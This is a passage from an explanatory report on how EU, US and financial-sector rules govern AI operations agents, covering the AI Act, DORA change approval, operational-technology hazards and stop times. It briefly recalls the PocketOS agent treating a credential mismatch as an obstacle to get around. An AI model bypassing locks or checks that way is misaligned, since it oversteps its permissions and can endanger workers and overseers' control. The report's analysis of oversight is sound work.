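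A company that sells an operations agent to all kinds of customers can't rely on the shop's position in the table. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a product advertised for broad use as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the seller consistently excludes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent at a power company. Splitting the product into several agents wouldn't help either, because the Commission would assess them as one system if they work together, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

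### Dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, had just come out and that the rest were still in development. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

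Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a system introduced before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for public authorities. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant change. If it does, few operations agents will stay exempt for long, since better models come out every few months.

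### Financial firms and the change rule

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. This covers changes made by an agent's command as well as those made by an engineer's script.

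Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which adds more detailed rules under DORA, requires firms to keep the people or departments that approve a change independent of those that request it or carry it out. Firms must also plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one. They need a separate procedure with adequate safeguards for emergency changes, which they must document, reassess and approve afterwards.

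A bank would already have a legal problem if it let an agent make an ordinary production change without a second approval, as AWS engineers reportedly did before the Cost Explorer outage. Calling the agent's involvement a coincidence would not be a defense. This supports the engineers who want to regulate access and changes without singling out AI.

DORA doesn't state that a person must approve every individual change, so a bank might approve a narrow class of routine changes in advance and let an agent make them. The bank might also argue that a second model is an independent approver, though that would be harder to defend if both models rely on the same logs. A plain restart may not count as a change, because the software and settings stay the same. The rule could therefore miss a badly timed restart of a bank's payment service while covering a harmless correction to a port number.

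A financial firm that follows the governance rules in financial services law also meets the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system.

### Pumps and breakers

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. A command to such equipment may be irreversible, because restoring the earlier setting doesn't reverse the physical effects. If an agent stops a large pump suddenly, the moving water can send a pressure wave through the pipe and burst it. Restarting the pump doesn't repair the pipe and may flood the street.

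Closing a circuit breaker can do irreversible harm, even though the breaker itself can be reopened. If an agent closes one while a crew is repairing the line, the current could kill somebody. Control rooms use locks and tags to prevent this. An agent that treats a lock as an obstacle to get around, as the PocketOS agent treated the credential mismatch, would be far more dangerous here than in a database.

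Stopping the agent isn't always safe. A furnace may be safest off, but a cooling pump may have to keep running. Engineers have to decide on the safe state for each machine in advance, because an emergency leaves little time to work it out.

On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced joint guidance on AI in operational technology from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The web version warns of models that drift over time and of AI that bypasses safety processes. For example, a model that learned how a new pump behaves can drift as the pump wears down.

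According to Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, operators should have procedures that prevent AI models from taking potentially dangerous actions without human intervention, and the AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. SC World's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* adds that the agencies stress anomaly detection.

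Human approval suits planned work, such as switching off a line for maintenance, when the operator has time to call the crew. It is too slow to protect equipment from a short circuit, which may damage it in less than a second. Protective relays already open breakers in that time by following fixed rules. They should remain independent of the agent so they still work if it gives a bad command or stops responding.

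### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has begun work on how a server can tell an agent from the person it works for, a problem that both Amazon and Microsoft ran into. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, "Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization", and asked for comments. The paper proposes a project on how companies could use existing identity standards to identify agents, limit what each may do and trace its actions.

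This could eventually give companies a common way to stop agents from inheriting an engineer's permissions. But a concept paper is an early step and creates no duties.

### Binding rules and open questions

| Text | Status | Role for people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III | A competent overseer who can override and stop the system | How fast a stop must work, and how many errors an overseer must catch |
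| The Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | None, since they only interpret which systems are high-risk | The final wording, due by the end of 2026 |
| DORA and its 2024 regulation | Binding since 17 January 2025 for financial firms | Independent approval of changes | Whether a person must approve each change |
| OT guidance from CISA and partners | Advice | Intervention before potentially dangerous actions | How quickly a person must be able to respond |
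| NIST's concept paper | Consultation | An identifiable person or organisation behind the agent's actions | The details of any later guidance |

The date for the final guidelines comes from Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's article.

None of these texts sets a maximum time between pressing a stop button and the agent's last action. A single limit wouldn't suit every system, because ten seconds is quick for a staged restart but far too slow for a breaker. An operator can, however, work out a limit for its own equipment. Suppose an agent controls a pump that would overfill a tank in 20 minutes. If staff need 12 minutes to notice the problem and 5 to decide what to do, the stop has to take full effect within 3 minutes, including the time the pump needs to slow down safely. If it can't, the operator has to run the pump more slowly, sound the alarm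 earlier or install a float switch that cuts off the flow automatically.
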